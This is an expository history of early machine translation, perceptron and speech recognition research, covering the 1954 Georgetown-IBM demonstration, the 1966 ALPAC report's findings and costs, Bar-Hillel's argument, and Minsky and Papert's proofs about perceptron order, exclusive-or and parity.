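# Machine translation, neural networks and speech recognition: fields written off after early failure that later succeeded

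## What was promised, and what it means for a skeptic to be wrong

Research on machine translation, neural networks and automatic speech recognition began in the 1940s and 1950s. Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one human language to another. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text. All three fields drew early enthusiasm, and the US military funded much of the work, but the results were disappointing. Between 1966 and 1976, influential critics and funders decided that the fields were poor investments. Today people use machine translation and dictation daily, and both rely mainly on neural networks.

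Whether the critics were wrong depends on exactly what they denied, and that depends on what the enthusiasts had promised.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters on a card punch. An IBM 701 computer read the cards and printed the sentences in English. The demonstration was meant from the start to persuade. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who was behind it, had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a skeptic, but came away arguing that a demonstration would attract research money, according to *Machine translation over fifty years*, by the historian of the field John Hutchins (2001).

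The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) lists the rules. The program could keep the Russian word order, swap two words, choose between two English equivalents by looking at the next word, choose by looking at the previous word, leave a word out, or put one in. Code numbers in the dictionary determined which rule applied. The Russian *gyeneral mayor* must be translated as "major general", so the entry for *mayor* carried the code 110, which made the program look back for a 21. It found a 21 in the entry for *gyeneral* and printed the pair in reverse. The program handled ambiguous words in much the same way. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program used the ending to choose, translating *uglya* as "coal" and *ugla* as "angle".

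Dostert chose sentences with simple structures and little ambiguity, most of them about chemistry. According to Asia Times, he first tried the procedure on people who knew no Russian. Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who worked out the rules, later listed 49 sentences, while IBM's press release mentioned more than sixty. The newspapers and magazines of the time printed only twelve in total, so Hutchins wonders in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* whether the organizers cut the demonstration short.

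The program was severely limited. Each rule could check only the neighboring word and could choose between at most two translations. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Michael Zarechnak, a member of the Georgetown group, also recalled that every verb was in the third person, which is nearly right, though one of the most widely quoted outputs was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The output was good English largely because Garvin had picked English equivalents that read well in those 49 sentences, and the program inserted "the" and "a" wherever those sentences needed them. It would very probably have failed on a new sentence from an ordinary chemistry journal.

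Dostert acknowledged that the experiment was small. He called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation in important areas of several languages might well have been achieved. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating computer on about the same schedule.

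Dostert also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used about one rule for every 42 items, but he was now allowing one for every 200, which would mean that language became more regular as the vocabulary grew. Hutchins notes that nobody knows how confident Dostert was of the figure. Few reporters picked up a hint of the difficulty in IBM's own press release, which stated that even this fragment of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

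Hutchins judged that all this had little scientific value but a large effect. American agencies funded machine translation heavily for the next decade, and groups started in other countries, notably the Soviet Union.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The Office of Naval Research began funding Frank Rosenblatt, a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, in July 1957 to work on a machine he called the perceptron. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. In the basic design, a grid of light sensors feeds a layer of "association units". Each unit is connected to a few randomly chosen sensors and switches on when enough of them are active. The active units send signals to a single response unit, which multiplies each signal by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. The machine outputs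 +1 (say, for "square") if the sum is positive and −1 (for "circle") if it is negative.

Learning means changing those weights. Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, defines several ways to do this, and the one that lasted is error correction. It changes the weights only after a wrong answer, when the weight on every active connection moves a step in the direction of the right answer. Let *a* be 1 for an active association unit and 0 for an inactive one, *w* the weight on its connection, and *t* the correct answer, +1 or −1. After an error, each *w* becomes *w* + *t* × *a* if the step size is 1.

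A perceptron with three association units, weighted 1, 1 and 0, can learn to give a positive sum for a square and a negative sum for a circle. The square switches on units one and two, and the circle switches on units two and three. The square gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is right, but the circle gives 1 + 0 = 1, which is wrong. The weights of the circle's two active units each drop by one, so the three weights are now 1, 0 and −1. The square now gives 1 and the circle gives −1, so both answers are right and learning stops, without anyone having given the machine a definition of a square. Rosenblatt's report also proves a convergence theorem, which states that repeated corrections of this kind will reach weights that get every training example right, provided that such weights exist.

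The version that the public heard about in 1958 learned more crudely, by strengthening whichever association units were active while the experimenter forced the correct response. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated how well such a machine would tell squares from circles if it had 100 association units for each answer and had seen 100 examples of each shape in various positions. It should be right 92 percent of the time on a figure it had already seen and 85 percent of the time on a new one. These were theoretical predictions, though Rosenblatt reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the main ones.

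The publicity promised much more than recognizing squares and circles. The Navy planned to build the first of its "Perceptron thinking machines" in about a year, for about $100,000. Rosenblatt told the *New York Times* that it "would be the first device to think as the human brain" (reprinted in Visionary Marketing, 2024). According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the *Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July. A Tulsa paper called the machine a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy.

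Three years later Rosenblatt complained that the press had shown all the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and insisted that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain and only incidentally a device for recognizing patterns. The complaint seems about half fair. In his own article in the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt announced the coming birth of a machine that would identify its surroundings without human training. He wrote that perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that one stage beyond that lay a translator that would listen in one language and speak in another. But he ended the article with a caution that the headlines left out, that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future".

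### Machines that recognized digits

Speech recognition had no single event of this kind. Its best-known early machine came from Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1952 and recognized the spoken digits from "oh" to nine. The sound energy of a vowel is concentrated at certain frequencies, called formants, which depend on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat. Plotting the two lowest formants against each other over the length of a word produces a trace, and the traces for "three" and "seven" look quite different. The machine compared the trace of each spoken word with ten stored patterns and picked the closest.

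Nilo Lindgren's survey *Machine recognition of human language* (*IEEE Spectrum*, March 1965) reports that the machine was right 97 to 99 percent of the time when engineers had adjusted its circuits to the speaker, and 50 to 60 percent when they had not. A 1958 successor was nearly perfect for one speaker, and others of the same sex could get 90 percent accuracy from it by changing the way they talked.

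Later machines handled other small parts of the problem. In 1959 James and Carma Forgie at the Lincoln Laboratory used a computer program to identify ten English vowels with 93 percent accuracy, as long as each one came between a *b* and a *t*, as in "bit" or "boot". In the same year Peter Denes and D. B. Fry, working in London, gave their recognizer a table of how likely one speech sound is to follow another. This improved recognition of individual sounds only a little but doubled the number of whole words the machine got right. The recognizer covered only four vowels and nine consonants.

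Until the mid-1950s, researchers generally believed that once they could split the sound of speech into its basic parts, automatic recognition would follow quickly, and that a larger vocabulary would then need little more than a larger machine. But in running speech, sounds blur into their neighbors, and they vary with the speaker and even the speaker's mood. Lindgren found that by 1965 no machine could handle continuous speech, and that none was likely to before 1970. Some engineers had moved to other work, and one said the field needed "a good idea". Much of the pessimism about speech recognition therefore came from people who had tried to build it, and it predated the best-known attack on the field by some years.

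### The verdicts and the recoveries in order

- **1966:** ALPAC, a committee set up for the US government's sponsors of translation research, judges machine translation a poor investment.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot compute.
- **1969:** John Pierce of Bell Laboratories publishes a letter attacking speech recognition research.
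- **1976:** ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brings its program on speech understanding to an end.
- **1980s:** Speech recognition recovers with statistical methods.
- **1986:** Neural networks revive, fifteen years after Rosenblatt's death by the count of IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026).
- **Around 1990:** Researchers at IBM bring statistical methods to machine translation.
- **2010s:** Neural networks take over in speech recognition and then in translation.

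These verdicts applied to particular lines of work, and artificial intelligence as a whole did not shrink with them. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), reports that membership of the main American interest group for the subject grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh also quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". People who doubted this were right, but Haigh adds that the critics of such boosters "were not always right" either. Explaining where they went wrong requires separating several things a doubter may mean.

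### Three things a skeptic may be claiming

Suppose a man of sixty starts memorizing an Italian dictionary and tells his friends he will be chatting with Romans by the summer. Anna says he won't manage it by then. This is a near-term claim, that success is not close. Ben says nobody learns to hold a conversation by memorizing a dictionary. This is a method claim, and it would apply even if the man gave himself ten years. Carla says he is too old ever to speak Italian, and that most of the Romans he will meet speak English anyway. Both are goal claims, the first that the goal is out of reach and the second that it is not worth pursuing.

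When summer comes, the man cannot order a coffee, and he throws the dictionary away. At that point all three friends look equally right. Then he moves to Rome, learns the language from his neighbors, and four years later speaks it comfortably and is glad he learned. Anna and Ben were right, and Carla was wrong. His early failure had never been much evidence for her claim, even though it seemed to vindicate her.

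The claims need different kinds of support. For a near-term claim, the current state of the work is often enough. A person who knew in 1954 that the Georgetown program had 250 vocabulary items, fitted to 49 sentences, had good grounds for doubting Dostert's three to five years. A method claim needs a reason why the approach will fail even if it is extended. For example, rules that use only the words immediately before and after cannot settle a meaning that depends on a word ten places back, however many such rules one adds. A claim that a goal is out of reach also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so a missed deadline is very little evidence for it.

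Critics seldom say which claim they are making, and "machines cannot translate" could be any of them. Claims about a method also tend to broaden. "Perceptrons cannot do this" may refer to a machine with one layer of adjustable weights or to every network that could be built from similar units, and evidence for the narrow reading does not support the broad one.

The skeptics' claims can be judged separately in each of the three recoveries. The near-term claim was right if the promised system failed to appear by roughly the promised date. The method claim was right if the eventual success came from a new approach and not the one the critics attacked, though how different an approach must be to count as new is open to argument. Eventual success refutes the claim that a goal was out of reach. It does not by itself refute the claim that the goal was not worth pursuing, because that judgment depends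 on costs and alternatives at the time, and a project that was a waste of money in 1966 could be a good investment thirty years later.

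## What the 1966 ALPAC report measured and concluded

In the early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation were funding research on machine translation and hearing sharply conflicting opinions of its promise. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise all three agencies. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964. The Academy published the committee's findings in November 1966 as *Language and Machines*.

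John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned within the year), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with the field's progress and left it. The committee also heard from people still active in the field, including Paul Garvin, who had worked out the rules for the 1954 demonstration. Garvin said he would not advise his own company to open a machine translation service, even one in which people corrected the output.

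The committee thought a government agency might support a field either because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or because the work clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance or meet an operational need. Most of the spending had a practical aim, so the committee judged the research by that aim. Given what Dostert had promised in 1954, this was fair. But it made the verdict depend heavily on whether the government was short of translations, and the first half of the report is mostly about human translators.

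### The supply of translators

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent documents to specialists working at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC wrote to them again and got 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the problem, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorized posts, and only one reported a lack of qualified people.

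American scientists also needed fewer translations than scientists elsewhere, since 76 percent of the papers in a sample from *Physics Abstracts* were in English. Studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanize "a small and already economically depressed industry". It also suspected that the government was translating too much. Referees for an American journal found 23 percent of 41 articles from a translated Soviet biophysics journal fit to publish, though in oncology the figure was 76 percent.

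The committee measured demand at the prices of the time. One program offered agencies free translations made abroad, and they requested five times as many as it could supply. The committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, reasoning that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That reasoning is sensible for setting a budget, but it left out people who might start reading translations if they became very cheap.

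### Prices and delays

Federal agencies paid between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words for human translation. The main machine system in use belonged to the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which had been translating about 100,000 Russian words a day since February 1964. People corrected the machine's output before it was used, a step called post-editing. A document took 109 days on average to come back, or 44 days if it had high priority. JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Outside contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or about 75 days for a typical document of 8,000 words.

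The delays came from post-editing, production and queues between the steps, not from the computer, which processed about 7,600 words an hour. Post-editing accounted for 31 percent of the cost, and recomposing the pages with their figures and equations accounted for another 40 percent. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for the post-edited machine translations, compared with $40 for its own human translators and $33 for contractors.

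The committee wrote that JPRS could do the same work for less than half the price. It was comparing JPRS's $16 per 1,000 English words with the Air Force's $36 per 1,000 Russian words, but a Russian text grows by about 35 percent in English. By the committee's conversion, JPRS charged $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60 percent of the Air Force figure. The true gap was wider because the $36 left out overhead. The committee also called the JPRS translations superior. Seven editors had ranked five translations from each source and generally preferred those from JPRS, but Carroll's statistical test could not rule out chance. The editors agreed almost unanimously that the worst of the ten was an unedited rough draft by a human.

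### How well people could read the output

In a 1965 study for the Air Force, the American Institutes for Research had people read the same Russian documents in three forms: raw machine output, post-edited machine output and ordinary human translation. ALPAC reported how much worse readers of the two machine versions did than readers of the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
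|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Raw machine output was clearly worse but far from useless. Surprisingly, post-editing hardly improved comprehension in the earth sciences.

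The committee also printed parts of four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Air Force system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses the same word for a cell and a cage and the same word for tissue and fabric. Another system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". A third often printed every candidate translation of a word and left the choice to the reader, as in the seeds of "onion/bow" that experimenters had sent up.

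Carroll ran the committee's own experiment on translation quality, described in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966). He compared three human and three machine translations from a Russian book on cybernetics. He picked 144 sentences at random from four passages and gave them to 18 Harvard science students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read it well. Each rater saw every sentence in only one of the six versions, out of context and in random order.

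The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text) and timed themselves with a stopwatch. A score of 5 meant that the general idea became clear only after considerable study. They then read the Russian original, or a careful new translation if they didn't know Russian, and scored how much it added to or corrected what they had understood. A high score on this second scale meant an unfaithful translation.

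The students gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate. The translations ranked in almost the same order for fidelity.

Despite the difference in averages, the scores for human and machine translations overlapped considerably. One source sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. One program translated it as "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which the students scored at 7.0 for intelligibility. The published human translation, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", scored 8.3 but was misleading. When the students saw the correct version, they judged that it corrected the human translation much more (5.7 on the second scale) than the program's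 (2.0). Another program's version, which included the phrase "automatic/slot mach. machine", scored 2.7 for intelligibility and took the students 27 seconds. Only three students rated each version, so the example is just an illustration.

### Post-editing

A person could still correct machine output that was too poor to use as it was, so the committee tested whether this saved work. It sent 23 translators two passages from the same book, one to translate and the other to post-edit from machine output. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, six found it about the same, eight found it easier, and one was undecided between the same and easier. The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks.

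Translators who found post-editing harder were normally faster, translating 11.9 words a minute compared with 6.5 for those who found it easier. When they switched to post-editing, the four fastest translators lost 34 percent of their output, while the four slowest gained 37 percent. Post-editing might therefore have been useful to an agency with many slow translators.

Hutchins complains that the committee passed over this mixed result in the body of its report and quoted at length a physicist who had found post-editing as slow as translating from scratch. The complaint is mostly right, although the committee does add in the main text that, by the Air Force's own figures, Air Force staff post-edited faster than they translated.

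### The cost per reader

Raw output was cheap to produce but cost its readers time, so the committee worked out how many readers it would take to cancel the saving. Its formula, for each 1,000 Russian words, was

*S* = *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub> − *W* × *N* × (*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>H</sub>)

Here *S* is the money saved by using the machine, *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*<sub>M</sub> and *T*<sub>H</sub> are the hours one reader needs for the machine and human versions.

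JPRS charged $21.60 per 1,000 words for human translation, while raw machine output cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. Reading 1,000 words took 0.08 hours in good English and, the committee assumed, 0.16 hours in raw output. At $10 an hour, the extra time cost 80 cents per reader. Raw output therefore saved 37 cents with 17 readers but lost 43 cents with 18. Hutchins's summary rounds this break-even point to 20 readers. One agency printed 175 copies of most of its translations, and with that many readers the loss would be about $126 per 1,000 words.

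The result depends on the assumption that raw output takes twice as long to read. That figure comes from Carroll's raters, who were timed while also scoring each sentence. In the committee's other evidence, readers were only 21 percent slower, which would raise the threshold to between 65 and 83 readers, depending on whether "slower" refers to speed or to time. But those faster readers also understood less, and the formula doesn't account for misunderstanding.

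The number of readers is a weaker point. The committee applied its formula to an imaginary agency whose 50 analysts each read 1,000 words of Russian a day. It multiplied this by 220 working days to get a yearly volume of 11 million words, which gives each translated word one reader. The figure of 175 came from a different agency and was a count of copies, which people may not have read. With one reader per word, raw machine output would save the imaginary agency about $145,000 a year under the committee's own formula.

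The committee offered its cost estimates "with diffidence". It had no price for human translation as rough as the machine's, so it had to compare raw machine output with a better product. Besides objecting to the cost, it regarded the use of unedited output as "regressive and unkind to readers" unless the savings were convincing.

### Bar-Hillel's argument

These measurements described the machines of 1964 and 1965. The best-known argument that machines would stay bad at translation was older and came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. He thought he had probably been the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that by 1958 about 150 people worked on it in the United States alone, at a cost of some $1.5 million a year. Many of them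 aimed for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human's. He believed he could almost prove this unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

The proof takes up a short appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). Its example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have separate words for the two. Readers know at once that the sentence means a playpen, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains that fact about the sizes of things.

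Bar-Hillel argued that looking at more of the text would not help a machine, because the surrounding words settle a word's meaning only for intelligent readers, who also use their knowledge of the world. He was replying to Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had argued that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word.

Colleagues usually asked why one could not give the machine that knowledge too. Bar-Hillel answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they infer most of them when needed. Someone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. A machine might in principle draw such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed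 how to make one do so as people do.

This is a very strong argument about methods, because systems built from dictionaries, grammar rules and neighboring words would fail on such sentences however far their builders extended them. But Bar-Hillel also wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could succeed, and he had much less support for that claim. He showed that nobody in 1960 knew how to give a machine general knowledge, and that doing so looked many orders of magnitude harder than building aids for translators. These were good reasons to doubt that success was near, but they didn't show that the goal was out of reach. He spent only one paragraph on the idea of giving a machine an encyclopedia.

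Bar-Hillel also admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occur, output of human quality needs a human to check it. He expected the last fifth of the problem to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, with a few percent always out of reach. He therefore wanted the field to give up full automation and find the cheapest division of labor between a machine and a post-editor. He warned against letting the machine pick a translation just because it was the most frequent, since the result would read smoothly and readers would not notice where it was wrong.

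The committee printed two statements by Victor Yngve of MIT. Yngve had written that the work had come up against "a semantic barrier", and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text. But he also told Pierce he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though nobody knew how soon.

### What the committee concluded

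The committee defined machine translation as producing a useful translation from machine-readable text without any human translating or editing. It found that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that nobody was about to. Later in the report, it wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It acknowledged that success might come suddenly, but thought this very unlikely.

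This is a claim about the near term and a judgment that the goal was not worth the government's money for practical purposes. The committee did not say that machines could never translate. It agreed with Yngve that researchers should press on "in the name of science", and added that it might have taken a different attitude if the need had been pressing.

The ALPAC report recommended spending on computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, and on practical improvements to translation. The committee wanted agencies to support computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it ever helped translators, and its list of suitable work included "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". The practical work covered better ways to measure quality, studies of delays, and tools for human translators. The committee admired a German military agency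 whose computer printed a list of the technical terms in each document with their translations. In a small trial, translators without the list took 66 percent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

The recommendations included no dollar amounts, and some of the Academy's reviewers feared that the report, read by itself, might end support for computational linguistics as well. They asked Pierce for a separate statement, which went out with the report. In it he proposed that the National Science Foundation pay for four or five research centers at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 to $3 million in all. He argued that the work had to be large because experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". By the committee's count, machine translation and related work had received about $20 million over ten years, so Pierce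 was asking for more per year than the government had spent on average, though for different research.

### Hutchins's assessment

Thirty years later Hutchins accepted much of this. He agreed that the translations were undoubtedly poor and did not seem to justify the money. He thought the committee was right to ask for translators' tools and more basic research on language.

His main criticism is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and almost only translation from Russian into English. It ignored commerce and industry, and countries that had to work in several languages every day. In the committee's defense, its sponsors were American agencies that wanted advice on their own spending. But the narrow scope limited what others could infer from the report, because a surplus of Russian translators in Washington was no evidence about the needs of a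 Canadian ministry or a Japanese manufacturer.

Hutchins also objects to the committee's use of the 1954 demonstration. The committee printed eleven of its sentences after the four samples of newer output and remarked that they were more readable. But the 1954 program had handled only sentences chosen for it, while the newer systems were translating an article they had not been prepared for. The committee also did not mention that two of the four newer systems were still prototypes. The comparison is certainly unfair as a measure of progress. However, the committee did state that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and its warning that such results were deceptively encouraging was sound.

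Hutchins's third criticism is that the $20 million figure overstates spending on machine translation research. The exact total was $19.8 million, which included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $35,000 for conferences, $101,000 for a group in England and $1.36 million for linguistic research in Pennsylvania that few people counted as machine translation even then. Removing these leaves about $18.2 million. As much as two thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million may also have paid for computer equipment, and subtracting that would leave just under $12 million. Hutchins himself estimates that $12 to $13 million went to actual machine translation research in the United States, which he says would still have been a large sum for a poor return.

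### How the finding spread

According to Hutchins, the report halted substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. For years, people tended to keep quiet about their interest in it.

The committee had found something much narrower, and its definition probably explains part of the difference. It counted only translation without human editing, so a system whose output people corrected and used was a failure by definition. The researchers were largely responsible for this. Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* describes how most of them had come to treat full automation at human quality as the only proper goal, so the committee could find that the field had failed "by its own criteria". They had hardly studied how people might use imperfect output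 and had ignored what translators wanted.

Careless repetition could then easily turn "no predictable prospect" into "impossible" and drop the report's qualifications. Only one short chapter and four of the twenty appendices dealt directly with machine translation. A reader who remembered the maritime piglets might well forget Yngve's confidence or the recommendation to fund experiments in translation. Pierce's separate statement shows that people inside the Academy had foreseen a version of this problem before the report came out.

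The report's direct effect on research was smaller than its reputation suggests, because several projects had already stopped. Hutchins lists the University of Washington and the University of Michigan, which stopped in 1962, and Harvard, which stopped in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding after 1963, though by then it had installed working systems at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a European atomic research center in Italy. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas project resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Fear of another such report lasted, and at a 1984 conference on computational linguistics, Margaret King introduced a panel titled "When is the next ALPAC report due?"

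## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons, and what they only conjectured

Three years after the ALPAC report, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs about perceptrons. Better translation machines could have overturned ALPAC's findings, but the proofs hold for every machine that fits Minsky and Papert's definition, however long anyone trains it. The two belonged to a rival school of artificial intelligence, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Minsky had been a classmate of Rosenblatt at the Bronx High School of Science. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that many people in computing remembered Minsky and Rosenblatt's quarrels at conferences around 1960 as "great spectator sport".

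### Perceptrons and their order

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, define a perceptron as a machine that reaches a decision in two stages. It first runs many small tests on a picture, each of which gives 1 or 0. They call these tests partial predicates, and in Rosenblatt's machine the association units carried them out. The perceptron then compares the weighted sum of the results with a threshold, and its output is 1 if and only if

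*w*<sub>1</sub>*φ*<sub>1</sub>(*X*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*φ*<sub>2</sub>(*X*) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*φ*<sub>n</sub>(*X*) > *θ*

where *X* is the picture, each *φ* is a test, each *w* is its weight and *θ* is the threshold. Learning changes the weights and the threshold but not the tests.

One of their examples is a seesaw with seven equally spaced positions, some of which hold a pebble. Test *i* checks for a pebble at position *i*, and its weight is *i* − 4. With a threshold of 0, the perceptron outputs 1 exactly when the seesaw tips to the right. Pebbles at positions 2 and 7, for instance, give a sum of −2 + 3 = 1, so the seesaw tips to the right.

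If its tests were unrestricted, a perceptron could compute anything, because a single test could solve the whole problem. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture each test needs to use. The order of a problem is the smallest number *k* for which some perceptron can solve it using tests that each use at most *k* points. The seesaw problem has order 1. Deciding whether a figure is convex, with no dents or holes, has order at most 3, however large the picture is. Each test checks two points and a third one between them, and fires if the outer two are black and the middle one is white. The figure is convex if no test fires.

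Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors. It could therefore solve only problems of order 40 or less.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest problem that a single threshold unit cannot solve is called exclusive-or. The unit has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Suppose it could do so with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and a threshold *θ*. Then:

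- With both inputs off, the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- With only the first on, the output must be 1, so *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ*.
- With only the second on, the output must be 1, so *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*.
- With both on, the output must be 0, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third lines gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, which contradicts the fourth line. No weights satisfy all four lines, so Rosenblatt's convergence theorem does not apply and training cannot find a solution.

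A perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or if each test looks at a single input, but people often leave out that condition when they summarize this result. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), an earlier paper with many of the book's main results, gives exclusive-or an order of 2. Adding one test that fires when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2, is enough to compute it. Rosenblatt's association units could look at many inputs at once.

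Another solution is to put a layer of threshold units, now called hidden units, between the inputs and the output. The first, *h*<sub>1</sub>, fires if *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 0.5, and the second, *h*<sub>2</sub>, fires if it exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 0.5.

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> | Output |
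|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew about multilayer networks long before the book. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, who used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that several layers can compute any logical function. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

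### Parity

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of a problem called parity, which is to decide whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity equals the number of points in the picture, which means that at least one test has to look at every point.

The proof begins by replacing the tests with simpler ones called masks. A mask fires if all the points in a certain group are black. Any test that looks at *k* points is equivalent to a weighted sum of masks of *k* points or fewer, so it is enough to consider perceptrons built from masks.

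Parity depends only on how many points are black, so a set of weights that computes it still works after any shuffle of the points. The average of the weights over all possible shuffles also works, and in that average, all masks of the same size have the same weight.

A picture with *n* black points sets off *n* of the one-point masks, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of the two-point masks, and so on. The perceptron's total is therefore a polynomial in *n* whose highest power is at most the size of the largest mask. The total must be above the threshold when *n* is 1, not above it when *n* is 2, above it again when *n* is 3, and so on, so it has to cross the threshold once for every point in the picture. A polynomial whose highest power is *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so the largest mask must be as large as the picture.

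To tell whether a picture on the Mark 1's grid had an odd or even number of black points, some association unit would have needed 400 connections instead of 40. Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron whose tests are masks needs every possible mask for this task, and that the weight required for the largest mask doubles with each added point. With only 20 points, there are about a million masks, and the largest weight must be over a million if the totals for odd and even pictures are to differ by at least 2. Storing the weights would take more memory than storing a list of every picture with an even number of black points. The machine would also have to see the all-black picture at least a million times to learn the largest mask's weight.

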